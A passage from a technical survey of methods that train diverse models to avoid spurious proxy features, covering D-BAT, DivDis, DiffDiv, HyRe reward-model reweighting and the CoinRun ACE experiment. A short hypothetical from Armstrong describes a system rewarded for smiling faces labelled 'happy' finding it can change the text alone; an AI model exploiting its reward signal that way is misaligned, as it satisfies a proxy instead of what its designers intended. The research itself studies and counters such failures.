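Mixed data is a problem for opposition too. Many unlabelled inputs may look just like training inputs, and on those the second model should agree with the first. Pagliardini and colleagues found that they needed a smaller $\alpha$ when the unlabelled data resembled the training data, since pushing too hard for disagreement could force the second model into wrong answers. Their values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 down to one millionth. Neither measure is better in general, because each suits a certain mix of unlabelled data, and a designer who doesn't know the mix can't tell which to use. Benoit and colleagues found that both methods are highly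 sensitive to the mix.

### Diversity without unlabelled data

The gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues needs only the training set. A model's input gradient lists how much its top score would change if each input feature changed a little, so it indicates which features the model is using. For two classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$, the penalty at a training point with features $h$ is

$$\delta_{g_1,g_2}(h)=\nabla_h g_1^{\star}(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_2^{\star}(h),$$

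where the star marks the score of the predicted class. The product is large when both classifiers respond to the same features in the same way. Close to a training point, a model's prediction is roughly its prediction at that point plus the gradient times the distance moved. The labels fix the first part for every model. The penalty makes the second part differ, so the models increasingly diverge on inputs further from the training data.

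On the four-block images, each block was used by some of the 32 models trained with this penalty. The best scores were 95.6% for digits, 81.8% for house numbers, 69.2% for clothing and 61.1% for the photographs. A disproportionate number of models still used the easier blocks. Coverage improved with more models, up to 96, the largest number tried.

Others had less success with the penalty. When Lee and colleagues doubled the height and width of the images, 16 models trained with it learned to use only the digit. On the confounded Waterbirds set, two models trained with it scored 33.4%, no better than two ordinarily trained models. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest this is because a network's gradients can be orthogonal in many ways while still encoding the same information. These tests put the method at a disadvantage, since it was designed for dozens of models and DivDis also had unlabelled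 images in which the blocks no longer matched each other. But even with those images, four DivDis heads reached only 53.4% on the photographs in the original images, well short of the 61.7% that Teney and colleagues got with 96 models.

The gradient penalty can therefore add candidates to the list without any new data. It does not guarantee that the intended rule will be among them, and Teney and colleagues are clear that choosing between the candidates still requires outside information. One of their datasets contains photographs of people doing six activities, each in a typical place, such as climbing on rock. They point out that the same photographs and labels could equally be used to train a model to recognise places.

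### What the unlabelled data bring in

DivDis and D-BAT use unlabelled images to produce new rules, but the images must include some on which the rules disagree. If they show only cows on grass and camels on sand, a head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background give the same answer for every image. The diversity loss then doesn't favour that pair, and can only push the heads towards some other feature or away from the correct labels.

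Lee and colleagues write that they made the problem tractable by using unlabelled data in which the intended and proxy features were not completely correlated. For Waterbirds, they used the validation set, whose makers had placed half of each kind of bird on the wrong background. For the chest X-rays, they sampled the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain. To do that, someone had to suspect that a model might rely on drains and know which images contained one. Among patients without a drain, the chance that the model ranked a sick patient above a healthy one rose modestly, from 71.7% to 73.7%.

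An unlabelled photograph of a cow on sand gives no evidence about whether the animal rule or the background rule is the intended one. But it makes training more likely to find this pair of rules than other pairs. If the unlabelled photographs came from a new camera but still showed every cow on grass, the heads might instead differ in how they respond to the camera. Lee and colleagues similarly describe the unlabelled set as specifying which directions of variation matter most to the designer. The set therefore adds outside information before anyone chooses a rule.

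The designer sometimes needs to know very little. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, the training and test images come from different hospitals. D-BAT raised accuracy on the test hospital's images from 80.3% to 93.1% when it used unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% when the unlabelled images came from another hospital. The designer only had to know that the system would be used outside the training hospitals and collect images from outside them, without working out which quirk of the training hospitals a model might exploit.

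This works less well when the designer guesses wrong about what will vary. In the car-and-truck experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues also tried unlabelled images with frogs, cats and other things in place of the vehicles. Accuracy on the vehicles dropped from 73.3% to 58.0%, not far above guessing. The method also works less well when the situations that would tell the rules apart are rare or haven't happened yet.

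Labels don't remove the need for varied data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) analyses learners that receive labelled data from several environments and look for a rule that holds in all of them. If the proxy feature behaves the same way in every environment, the right rule can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. A learner can gain more from a few diverse environments than from many similar ones.

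### Finding or generating the missing examples

For a large and varied dataset, it may not be clear what suitable unlabelled data would look like. Rubinstein and colleagues raise this problem for ImageNet and instead train models to disagree on hard training examples. They weight each example by how badly the ensemble does on it, so the models are pushed to disagree mostly on images they get wrong. Averaging 50 models trained this way gave 50.6% accuracy on a set of especially difficult photographs, compared with 38.8% for an ordinary ensemble of 50.

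This can help when the training set has exceptions, such as a cow on sand, because they are hard for a model that relies on the background. Under perfect confounding, there are no exceptions. The models can also disagree too much. In the version that was best at detecting corrupted images, the five members gave five different answers to ordinary test photographs, so at least four of the five were wrong each time.

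Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, go further and generate images that the training data lacks. Their method, DiffDiv, trains a diffusion model on the same confounded data as the classifiers. A diffusion model is a network that creates images by removing noise step by step. Even if every heart in the training set is one colour, the model sometimes draws a heart in another colour. DiffDiv then trains an ensemble of classifiers to disagree on 3,000 of the generated images, which are neither labelled nor filtered.

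Early in training, the diffusion model produces many new combinations, but the images are poor. Late in training, it reproduces the original data almost perfectly, and the new combinations disappear. The useful images tend to come from a period in between.

Scimeca and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 classifiers on coloured shapes and two sets of faces, with several features perfectly confounded in each dataset. Without a diversity loss, all 100 classifiers used the same feature: colour for the shapes, ethnicity for the first set of faces and pale skin for the second. When the diversity loss was applied to generated images, up to 11% of the classifiers used another feature on the shapes, and up to 23% and 9% did so on the two sets of faces. Using real images with feature combinations missing from the training data raised the figures for faces to as much as 38% and 14%.

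These shares are small, and they slightly overstate the method's success. A classifier counted as using a feature if it scored higher on that feature's test set than on the others, even if the score was not high. Many of the classifiers also no longer fit the original data. In the shapes data, every feature predicts the training label perfectly, so a candidate rule should score close to 100%. The ordinary ensemble did, but the average was about 78% in the two ensembles where 11% of classifiers used a feature other than colour. At most 2 classifiers in 100 used shape, so a designer who intended shape would have had very few candidates.

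DiffDiv removes the need to collect new images, such as a cow in the desert, but it relies on the diffusion model's inductive bias to treat colour and shape, or animal and background, as parts that can be recombined. The designer also has to decide when to stop training the diffusion model. Scimeca and colleagues counted the new combinations among the generated shapes with a classifier trained on the full dataset, including the combinations they had withheld, and chose stopping points by the diversity of the resulting ensembles. A designer with only confounded data would need some other signal for when to stop.

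### Recent methods, including for language models

Newer image methods still leave the designer to decide where models should differ. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads on satellite and aerial images. It blurs each image with probability 0.3, trains the heads to label the clear images correctly, and pushes them to disagree on the blurred ones. This needs no extra data, but the heads learn to differ about blur, which the designer chose, and blurring a photo of a cow on grass doesn't separate the cow from the grass. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, ask for disagreement on only a subset of the unlabelled inputs, which is a better fit for data where only a minority of inputs distinguish the rules.

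Language models have a version of the random-seed problem. In one kind of reinforcement learning without correct answers, a model answers the same question many times and training rewards whichever answer is most common. If the model has a favourite wrong answer, drawing more samples only confirms it. *Dual Consensus* (2026) makes a second model, the "explorer", by training a copy to unlearn the dominant answer. It then scores each answer $a$ by the harmonic mean of its frequency $p_0(a)$ in the original model and $p_1(a)$ in the explorer:

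$$S(a)=\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}.$$

Suppose the original model gives the wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 20%, while the explorer gives the wrong answer 5% of the time and the right one 40%. The wrong answer scores 0.09 and the right one 0.27, so training now rewards the right one. But if the dominant answer had been right, training would have rewarded the wrong one at the same frequencies. The proof that this method beats a majority vote assumes that the dominant answer is wrong and that unlearning suppresses it while preserving the true answer. That may often hold in practice, since a correct answer might be harder to unlearn, but disagreement between the two models doesn't show which answer is right.

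Language models can also write down candidate rules. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for proxies in text classification by giving a language model batches of unlabeled training texts and asking for surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, the model returns a description, a short justification and a small program that tests whether a text contains it. A person can read this list much more easily than the heads of a neural network, and can run the programs on the training set to see how well each pattern matches the labels. But to judge that a pattern isn't necessary, the language model already needs some idea of the intended task, which it has to get from the prompt or from what it learned about people's tasks in its own training.

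## Testing whether the intended rule is on the list

No selection method can recover the intended rule if every candidate is a proxy rule. Benoit and colleagues studied this problem by training D-BAT and DivDis ensembles and testing the members on new data where the proxy no longer predicted the label. They scored each ensemble by its best member's accuracy, as if a perfect selector had chosen that member. If an ensemble scores badly on this measure, it doesn't contain the intended rule.

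Many of the ensembles did badly because of the mix of unlabelled data and the choice of network, and training more models did not fix either problem.

### The mix of unlabelled data

Benoit and colleagues began with the four-quadrant example, with "left or right" as the intended rule and "above or below" as the proxy. They assumed that the first model had learned the proxy and worked out which straight line through the centre a second model would learn. To compare only the two losses, they trained the DivDis models one after another, as D-BAT does.

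The answer depends on the agreement share of the unlabelled points:

| Agreement share | Second model with D-BAT | Second model with DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rules opposed) | Intended rule | Diagonal |
| 0.5 (rules unrelated) | Proxy rule reversed | Intended rule |

Pagliardini and colleagues used the result at a share of 0 to argue against mutual information. When the share is 0.5, half of the unlabelled points lie in the training quadrants, and the only line that disagrees with the proxy on every unlabelled point is the proxy reversed. That line gets every training label wrong, so a designer would at least notice the failure.

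DivDis looks for a line that agrees with the first model on half of the unlabelled points. For a share $r$ between 0 and 0.5, that line makes an angle with the horizontal of

$$\phi(r)=\frac{\pi}{2}-\arctan\!\left(\frac{1-2r}{1-r}\right).$$

This gives 45° at $r=0$ and 90°, the intended rule, at $r=0.5$. At $r=0.25$ it gives about 56°, and that line would classify about 83% of the whole square correctly. It also fits all the training points, so nothing in the training data shows that it differs from the intended rule.

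Image classifiers showed the same pattern. Benoit and colleagues used the images that join a digit to a car or truck, with the vehicle as the intended feature, and varied how often digit and vehicle matched in the unlabelled set. D-BAT did best when none of the unlabelled images matched and DivDis when half did, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other proportions. As the proportion of matches approached 1, both methods dropped to chance, because the unlabelled set then contained almost no images that distinguished the vehicle from the digit.

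The pattern remained even when Benoit and colleagues picked the best weight on the diversity loss separately for each share. A poor match can lower the score only slightly, though. On photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the intended feature and gender as the proxy, D-BAT scored 84.6% at a share of 0 and 82.8% at 0.5, while the sequential DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1%. Both lost about ten points or more at a share of 1.

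### Seven diverse rules that all fail

Benoit and colleagues proved that training many models that all disagree with one another does not guarantee that at least one of them is good.

Take four new inputs with two possible labels, and let the right answers be 1111. Here are seven candidate rules, each written as its answers to the four inputs:

$$1010,\quad 1100,\quad 1001,\quad 0000,\quad 0101,\quad 0011,\quad 0110.$$

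Any two of the seven rules agree on at most half of the inputs. For example, 1010 and 1100 agree on the first and last, and 1010 and 0101 agree on none. This is as much diversity as DivDis requires. But 0000 gets every input wrong and the other six rules get two right, so even a perfect selector does no better than random guessing does on average.

The intended rule agrees with each of the seven on at most two inputs, so it could also join this list, and no other rule could. But the diversity requirement treats all eight rules alike. Leaving out any one of them gives seven equally diverse rules, and here the intended rule is the one left out.

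The general proof uses a Hadamard code, a set of $2N$ strings of $N$ bits, any two of which differ in at least half of their positions. The standard construction works when $N$ is a power of two. Flipping the same positions in every string doesn't change where the strings differ, so Benoit and colleagues flip whichever positions make one string match the right answers, then remove that string. The remaining $2N-1$ strings give the answers of $2N-1$ diverse rules, none of which is right on more than half of the $N$ inputs.

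Even $2N-1$ rules are a tiny part of what a network could learn. If it is flexible enough to fit the training data and still give any answers at all elsewhere, then with $q$ classes and $N$ new inputs it has

$$q^{N}$$

possible labellings to choose from. That is 16 for the example above and about 1.1 trillion for 40 photographs of cows and camels.

The proof shows that a useless diverse list exists, but not that training will produce one. Networks learn some labellings far more easily than others, and diversification methods depend on this to find anything useful.

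### What the network contributes

Benoit and colleagues measured this tendency with an agreement score. They labelled a training set by some rule, trained two networks on it from different starting weights, and counted how often the two gave the same answer to new inputs. A high score means networks of this kind consistently learn the rule.

On small photographs sorted into two groups of five categories, the human labelling scored 0.83 and random labels on the new images scored 0.63. The rules that D-BAT and DivDis found scored 0.82 and 0.81, so networks learn these rules easily. But the rules matched the intended one poorly, with accuracies of 60.1% and 57.3%, where chance was 50%.

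A better starting point can help a great deal. On the perfectly confounded Waterbirds data, a standard 50-layer image network called ResNet-50 reached these worst-group accuracies:

| | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |

Diversification adds at most 16 points to a network with random starting weights, and pretraining adds about 22 points to ordinary training. Together they add about 60. These methods therefore succeed because of inductive bias as well as diversity. Some of that bias is outside information, since ImageNet's labels distinguish dozens of kinds of bird.

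It is hard to know in advance which network has the right bias. Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, and the second best scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best. On Waterbirds, DivDis fell from 70.5% to 49.4% when the same architecture was pretrained without labels. A different architecture, a vision transformer pretrained with labels, was the best choice on a dataset of household objects, but DivDis scored 22.7% with it on Waterbirds. Accuracy on ImageNet didn't reliably predict the best choice either.

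### Adding more candidates

These methods can produce any number of models, but a longer list did not make up for a mediocre network in these tests. With a perfect selector, D-BAT with the transformer scored 57.1% on Waterbirds whether the list had two, three, four or five models. The third, fourth and fifth models scored only about 45% each, so the second remained the best. DivDis, with its own second-best network, stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%.

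DivDis got worse with 64 heads. Benoit and colleagues suspect that training handles the diversity loss badly when the loss is averaged over so many pairs of heads, so a better method might gain more from a long list. Teney and colleagues, however, found more of the features in their four-block images as they increased the number of models to 96. But in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried four ways of making an ensemble of language models more diverse, and none of the resulting ensembles predicted unfamiliar text better than an ordinary one, although one of the methods had helped on images.

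Researchers usually can't count how many rules a list is missing. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, avoided this problem by using puzzles small enough that a program can list every valid answer, such as finding all the causal graphs that fit a set of experiments. For each puzzle, they sampled as many answers from a language model as there were valid ones. On puzzles with 125 or 160 valid answers, three leading models of 2025 gave only valid answers, but repeated so many that they found only 58% to 79% of the full list.

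If one draw produces rule $h$ with probability $p(h)$, then the chance that $N$ independent draws include it at least once is

$$1-(1-p(h))^{N}.$$

A rule that comes up in 1% of draws has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws. The chance is under 10% for a rule that comes up in 0.1% of draws, and a rule with probability zero never appears. The same calculation applies to networks trained from random seeds. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of draws on a set of logic puzzles, coverage didn't reliably improve.

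Asking for the missing kind of answer worked better. In one test, none of seven models found any valid logical expressions with more than three operators. When the prompt specified the number of operators, four of the seven found some, and the best found 17.2% of them. Three of the seven then covered less of the list overall, because they made fewer draws of simple expressions. Writing the prompts also required knowing how many valid expressions there were of each length, which a designer would not know for a real problem.

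### Several proxies at once

Photographs usually contain more than one proxy, so the members of an ensemble can differ and still all be wrong. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this. Each image shows a car on a city or country background, beside an object such as a fire plug or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

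In a version of the dataset where the background and the object both match the car in every training image, a DivDis ensemble could have one head that uses the background and another that uses the object. Both heads would fit the training labels. If the unlabelled images mixed cars, backgrounds and objects evenly, the heads' answers on them would also be independent, so every loss would be at its minimum even though neither head used the car.

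On the actual UrbanCars data, an ordinary model scored 97.6% on images with the same mix of backgrounds and objects as the training data. Its score fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were. Li and colleagues then tried methods for removing a known proxy. One method, which resampled the training data using labels for the object, eliminated the loss from misleading objects but increased the loss from misleading backgrounds to 60.2 points, 3.9 times that of the ordinary model.

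Methods that infer the proxy themselves had the same problem. One of them, EIIL, treats whatever a partly trained model relies on as the proxy. Networks learn to use the background first here, so stopping that model after one pass through the data led EIIL to suppress the background, and misleading objects then lowered accuracy by 24.7 points. With two passes, misleading objects lowered accuracy by only 6.8 points, but misleading backgrounds now lowered it by 21.5.

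Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model in which each feature casts a weighted vote. Let $s_c$ be the weight of the intended feature and $s_j$ the weight of proxy $j$. The model answers correctly when

$$s_c+\sum_{j\ \text{helpful}} s_j-\sum_{j\ \text{misleading}} s_j>0.$$

Suppose the car has weight 1, and the background and the object have weight 2 each. If only the object is misleading, the total is $1+2-2=1$ and the model is right. Training the model to ignore the background changes the total to $1-2=-1$, so the model gets these images wrong, because the background no longer cancels out the object. On images where both proxies mislead, the total rises from $-3$ to $-1$, so the model is still wrong. The model is right every time only when it ignores both proxies.

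In this linear model, removing a proxy never lowers worst-group accuracy, so an incomplete list of proxies is still useful. Alavi found the same on bird photographs with two proxies, the background and a watermark. Removing only the background as a cue raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, although accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

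However, the benefit does not extend to proxies that nobody has listed. In a test with eight proxies, Alavi removed four, and accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

Choosing a network is also harder when there are several proxies. Benoit and colleagues built a training set in which three rules agreed on every image: the intended rule, a proxy that a simple fully connected network learns most easily, and another that a small ResNet learns most easily. They then changed only the unlabelled images. When the intended rule was opposed to the first proxy and unrelated to the second, D-BAT scored 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When they swapped the two proxies, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. D-BAT needs unlabelled images in which the intended rule is opposed to whatever its first model has learned. A designer who has thought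 of only one proxy may collect images in which the intended rule is opposed to the wrong proxy.

Li and colleagues' remedy is an ensemble with a separate output layer for each known proxy and a classifier that selects which layers to use for each image. It works on UrbanCars because the designer has named both proxies, and its accuracy fell only 5.9 points there when both were misleading.

### Signs that a list is incomplete

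Labeling some new inputs can show that the list is incomplete, most clearly when every candidate gets the same input wrong. With two classes, this can happen only on inputs where all the candidates agree, because if two disagree, one of them is right.

On each of the four inputs, three of the seven rules above are right, but no rule is right on all four. The first input's label leaves only 1010, 1100 and 1001, the second leaves only 1100, and the third rules that out too. A designer should therefore check whether any one candidate gets all the labels right.

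Labelling errors make this test less reliable. Suppose that labellers are wrong 5% of the time, that the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the intended rule is missing from the list, and that a missing rule is equally likely to give either answer. If every candidate disagrees with the label on the same case, the probability that the rule is missing rises from 10% to about 53%. After three such cases, it is above 99%.

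Robots that learn from people face the same problem. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a person who keeps pushing a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of possible goals doesn't include distance from the table. A standard method would still pick whichever listed goal fits the pushes best. Bobu and colleagues instead model the probability of a human input $u$ under goal $\theta$ as

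$$P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)},$$

where $C_\theta(u)$ is the cost of the resulting movement under that goal. If $\beta$ is 0, the person acts at random, and a large $\beta$ means that they pursue the goal almost perfectly. The robot estimates $\beta$ along with the goal. If the pushes look close to random under every goal on the list, the list probably lacks the right one.

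This test works less well as the list grows, because some wrong goal will explain a few inputs fairly well, and the remaining mismatch will look like noise. Bobu and colleagues conclude that the robot needs many more inputs, until no single goal can explain them all. The same is true of classifiers. If 64 wrong candidates each answer new cases as if by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all of the first six labels right.

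We can sometimes tell without labels that the list is incomplete. If a different architecture or a differently pretrained network produces a rule that the ensemble lacked, the list was missing that rule, and there may be more to find. But an ensemble that produces only repeats doesn't show that the list is complete, because its networks may have a strong inductive bias, like the 32 networks that all learned the digit in Teney and colleagues' images.

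Designers can also edit images and see whether the model's answers change. Li and colleagues found that image classifiers treated a watermark as a sign of a cardboard carton, because many carton photographs in ImageNet have one. Pasting a watermark onto every test image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. A list with only background and texture as proxies would not have included watermarks.

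A model that relies on many proxies can pass a test that edits one proxy at a time and checks whether the answer changes. In Alavi's experiment with eight proxies, changing one rarely changed the answer, because the other seven still supported it. The test detected none of the proxies in three of five runs. Measuring how much each edit changed the model's score for its answer detected all eight.

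Someone still has to think of the edit. Alavi tried to automate this by having a language model compare images the classifier got wrong with ones it confidently got right, and suggest what differed. On UrbanCars, the language model identified both the background and the object. On celebrity photographs, it identified gender, but the automatic image editor couldn't change that reliably, and retraining on the edited images gave no improvement.

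## Choosing with human labels

If the list contains both the animal rule and the background rule, one labelled photograph of a cow on sand can be enough to choose between them, but another photograph of a cow on grass doesn't help. The number of labels needed depends heavily on which inputs people label.

### Labelling the inputs that divide the candidates

After training the DivDis heads, Lee and colleagues rank every unlabelled input $x$ by the total distance between the heads' answers,

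$$\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the prediction of head $i$. A person labels the few inputs at the top of the ranking, and the designer keeps the head that gets most of them right. This is active querying. The alternative is to label a random sample. People can do that before anyone has trained a model, but they will spend many of their labels on inputs where the heads agree.

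On the images that join a digit to a car or truck, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better of two heads. With randomly chosen labels, it took about 32. Half of the unlabelled images were distinguishing situations, so a few random labels would have been enough if each head had followed one rule exactly. The heads were probably too noisy for that, since the better one was only a little over 75% accurate.

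Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods that train on new labels. One adds the labelled examples to the training set and trains as usual. The other trains an ordinary network and then retrains its last layer on a balanced set of new examples. On perfectly confounded bird and celebrity photographs, DivDis with 4 labels had better worst-group accuracy than either method with 128. The comparison favours DivDis somewhat, because it had also trained on unlabelled images in which the confounded features did not always occur together. But a large gap makes sense, because DivDis needs labels only to choose between two finished heads, while the other methods use them to adjust a network's weights.

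A person can sometimes choose without labelling anything new. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that matter most to a network's answer. Lee and colleagues applied it to a training image of a digit and a vehicle. Both heads gave the same answer, but Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one and the vehicle for the other. Anyone who knows that the vehicle is the intended feature can pick the right head from that single image. The outside information here is the person's knowledge of the task. Grad-CAM would help less if the two features occupied the same part of the image, like the colour and shape of one object.

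### How many labels a choice takes

Three labels are enough to pick out the intended rule from among eight candidates if the labeller never makes mistakes and each photograph splits the remaining candidates evenly. If four candidates answer "cow" and four answer "camel" for the first photograph, its label removes four of them. The second label leaves two, and the third leaves one.

The candidates may not divide so neatly. Suppose the eight candidates disagree on only seven photographs, and on each of these a different candidate disagrees with all the others. If the intended rule is the eighth candidate, which is always in the majority, each label removes only one candidate and the choice takes seven labels. In general, choosing among $K$ candidates with yes-or-no labels takes at least $\log_2 K$ labels in the worst case, and never more than $K-1$ if each label goes to an input on which the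 remaining candidates disagree.

The DivDis ranking favours inputs that split the heads evenly. When $a$ of the $K$ heads firmly give one answer and the rest firmly give the other, the score is proportional to $a(K-a)$. With eight heads, that is 16 for a four-four split and 7 for a one-seven split. But the ranking is fixed before labelling starts, so the top few inputs may all split the heads in the same way. If they do, and the labels are error-free, the labels after the first rule out no more heads. A designer with a long list of candidates should rank the inputs again after each label, counting only the candidates that are left.

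Repeated splits do help when labellers make mistakes. With two candidates and a 10% chance of error on each label, a single distinguishing label picks the wrong candidate 10% of the time. The majority of five independent labels is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{5-k}\approx 0.0086,$$

or about 0.9%. Labels for inputs where the two candidates agree don't affect this, since they raise or lower both scores together.

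If only 2% of the unlabelled inputs are distinguishing situations, a person who labels inputs at random needs about 250 labels on average to get those five, and about 460 to be 95% sure of getting at least five. With active querying, five labels might be enough if the distinguishing inputs are in the pool and the candidates disagree on them.

Lee and colleagues prove a general bound for random labels. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in error rate between the best and second-best of $N$ heads on the new data. To pick the best head with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

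$$m=\frac{2(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels. The best head wins whenever every head's measured error rate is within $\Delta/2$ of its true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, puts the chance that a given head misses this range at no more than $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. Multiplying by $N$ covers all the heads, and setting the result equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

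For two heads, a gap of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 35 labels. With 64 heads it rises only to 63. The gap has a much larger effect, since reducing it to 0.1 raises the bound for two heads to 876. The bound can also be far higher than necessary. If 2% of inputs are distinguishing, one candidate is always right and the labels contain no errors, then $\Delta$ is 0.02 and the bound is about 21,900 labels. But a single distinguishing label would be enough to identify the right candidate, and about 150 random labels have a 95% chance of including one.

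### Weighting the candidates instead of picking one

After one or two labels, it may be too early to discard a candidate. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keep every candidate and adjust its weight. Their method, HyRe, uses reward models, which score a chatbot's responses by how much people would like them. They attached 100 heads to one reward model and trained all of them on the same standard set of preference data. A new user then compares a few pairs of responses, and head $k$ gets the weight

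$$w_k\propto e^{-\mathcal{L}_k},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the number of comparisons that the head got wrong. Each mistake divides a head's weight by $e$, about 2.7. Bayes' rule would give the same factor if 27% of the labels were wrong, so the method is cautious about any single label.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit, so one mislabelled example can push a good head's weight almost to zero. On a set of questions that a chatbot should decline, ten labelled examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when HyRe weighted heads by counting their mistakes, but only to 62.3% when it used cross-entropy.

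Weighting an ensemble using very few labels can work worse than weighting its members equally. On RewardBench, a broad test of reward models, the smaller of two ensembles scored 87.1% with equal weights. With weights chosen using labeled examples, it scored 86.5% with one example from each type of data, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. The best possible weights, worked out from the test answers, gave 93.1%.

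Another test used the same heads with two sets of human preferences, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Examples from the harmlessness set raised accuracy on that set from 50.9% to 57.7% and lowered accuracy on the helpfulness set from 66.3% to 64.2%. Examples from the helpfulness set raised accuracy on that set to 68.4%. The training data and heads were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the new labels. A model trained directly on harmlessness data reached 73.3%, which suggests that no weighting of these heads comes close to the rule behind that data. HyRe gave no improvement on four datasets where the new inputs differed in kind from the training inputs, including satellite and wildlife photographs, probably because none of the heads had learned a suitable rule.

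### One human choice in CoinRun

A person can also choose between goals. The best-known attempt at this is the CoinRun experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the British company Aligned AI. It grew out of what Armstrong calls concept extrapolation, extending the concepts behind a goal to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a system that earns reward for images of smiling people with "happy" written on them. When the system finds that it can change the text without changing the face, it should produce several candidates for what its reward was about. Armstrong also explains why unlabelled data matter so much. If every training image shows two zeros or two ones, stacked vertically, any single curve of either digit is enough to predict the label,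 so there are hundreds of candidate rules. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one narrow the useful candidates to "top digit" and "bottom digit".

The CoinRun experiment started with an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The data for each time step were the last two images of the game, with a grey bar across the top encoding the agent's action. The agent then explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right, recorded the first 50 time steps of each level and received no reward.

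ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded moments from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, $R_0$, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end, and $R_1$, to getting the coin. A person then looked at two images, one that scored highly under each candidate, and picked the $R_1$ image as the one that showed success. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using $R_1$ as its reward.

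Armstrong and colleagues tested it on 50,000 further levels, along with a "prudent" version that skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.70% |

In the level where the standard agent got stuck jumping against the end wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another level, where the coin lay close to some monsters, the standard agent stayed away, while the ACE agent went straight for the coin.

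The person's choice is information about the reward that training lacked, since every training level was equally consistent with $R_0$ and $R_1$, as were the 50 unrewarded ones. The abstract's claim that the agent uses "no new reward information" in the new environment is true in the sense that the game gave no reward there. Armstrong and colleagues themselves call the choice a "single bit of information", and add in a footnote that the agent will eventually be able to make it alone. To do so, it would need some other reason to prefer coins, such as an assumption about what people usually want from games.

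In the table, pursuing both candidates raised the success rate by 6.3 points over the standard agent, and having a human choose between them added another 6.3. None of the four agents continued training on the new levels with "go right" as its reward, so some of the gain could come from practice on those levels. That seems unlikely to explain much of it, since the original training had lasted 200 million time steps. Armstrong and colleagues also give no score for an agent trained on moved coins with the true reward, so it is hard to know whether the coins missed in the other 28% of levels reflect the wrong goal or a lack of skill.

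Pursuing both goals worked fairly well because they barely conflict, since an agent can pick up the coin and then continue right. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggests combining candidate goals with diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms, but concedes that this fails when one goal rewards what another penalizes. Combining goals also doesn't help a classifier, which has to choose a label for the cow on sand.

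News coverage made the role of the human choice less clear. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, wrote that ACE tests which of its two objectives best accounts for the new data. Unrewarded levels can't show which objective does, for the reason above. Kahn also reported that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many levels, and that the company hoped to need none in advance.

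The 2023 paper describes ACE as proprietary and doesn't explain how it generates the two candidates, so nobody else could repeat the experiment from the paper alone. No outside team seems to have published a replication. In 2025, an overlapping team, Daniels and colleagues, published a method under the same name, with its full loss function. The method trains two heads on the labelled data and ranks the unlabelled inputs by how likely the heads are to disagree on them. It then trains the heads to disagree more confidently on only the top-ranked inputs. The designer sets how many inputs to use, based on a guess at how often the two rules differ.

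Daniels and colleagues tested this on image and text classifiers, not on CoinRun. They suggest using a few labels from the new setting to choose a head, but in their main comparison they used the correct test answers to match heads to rules. Those results therefore measure how good the candidate heads are, not how easily a person could choose between them.

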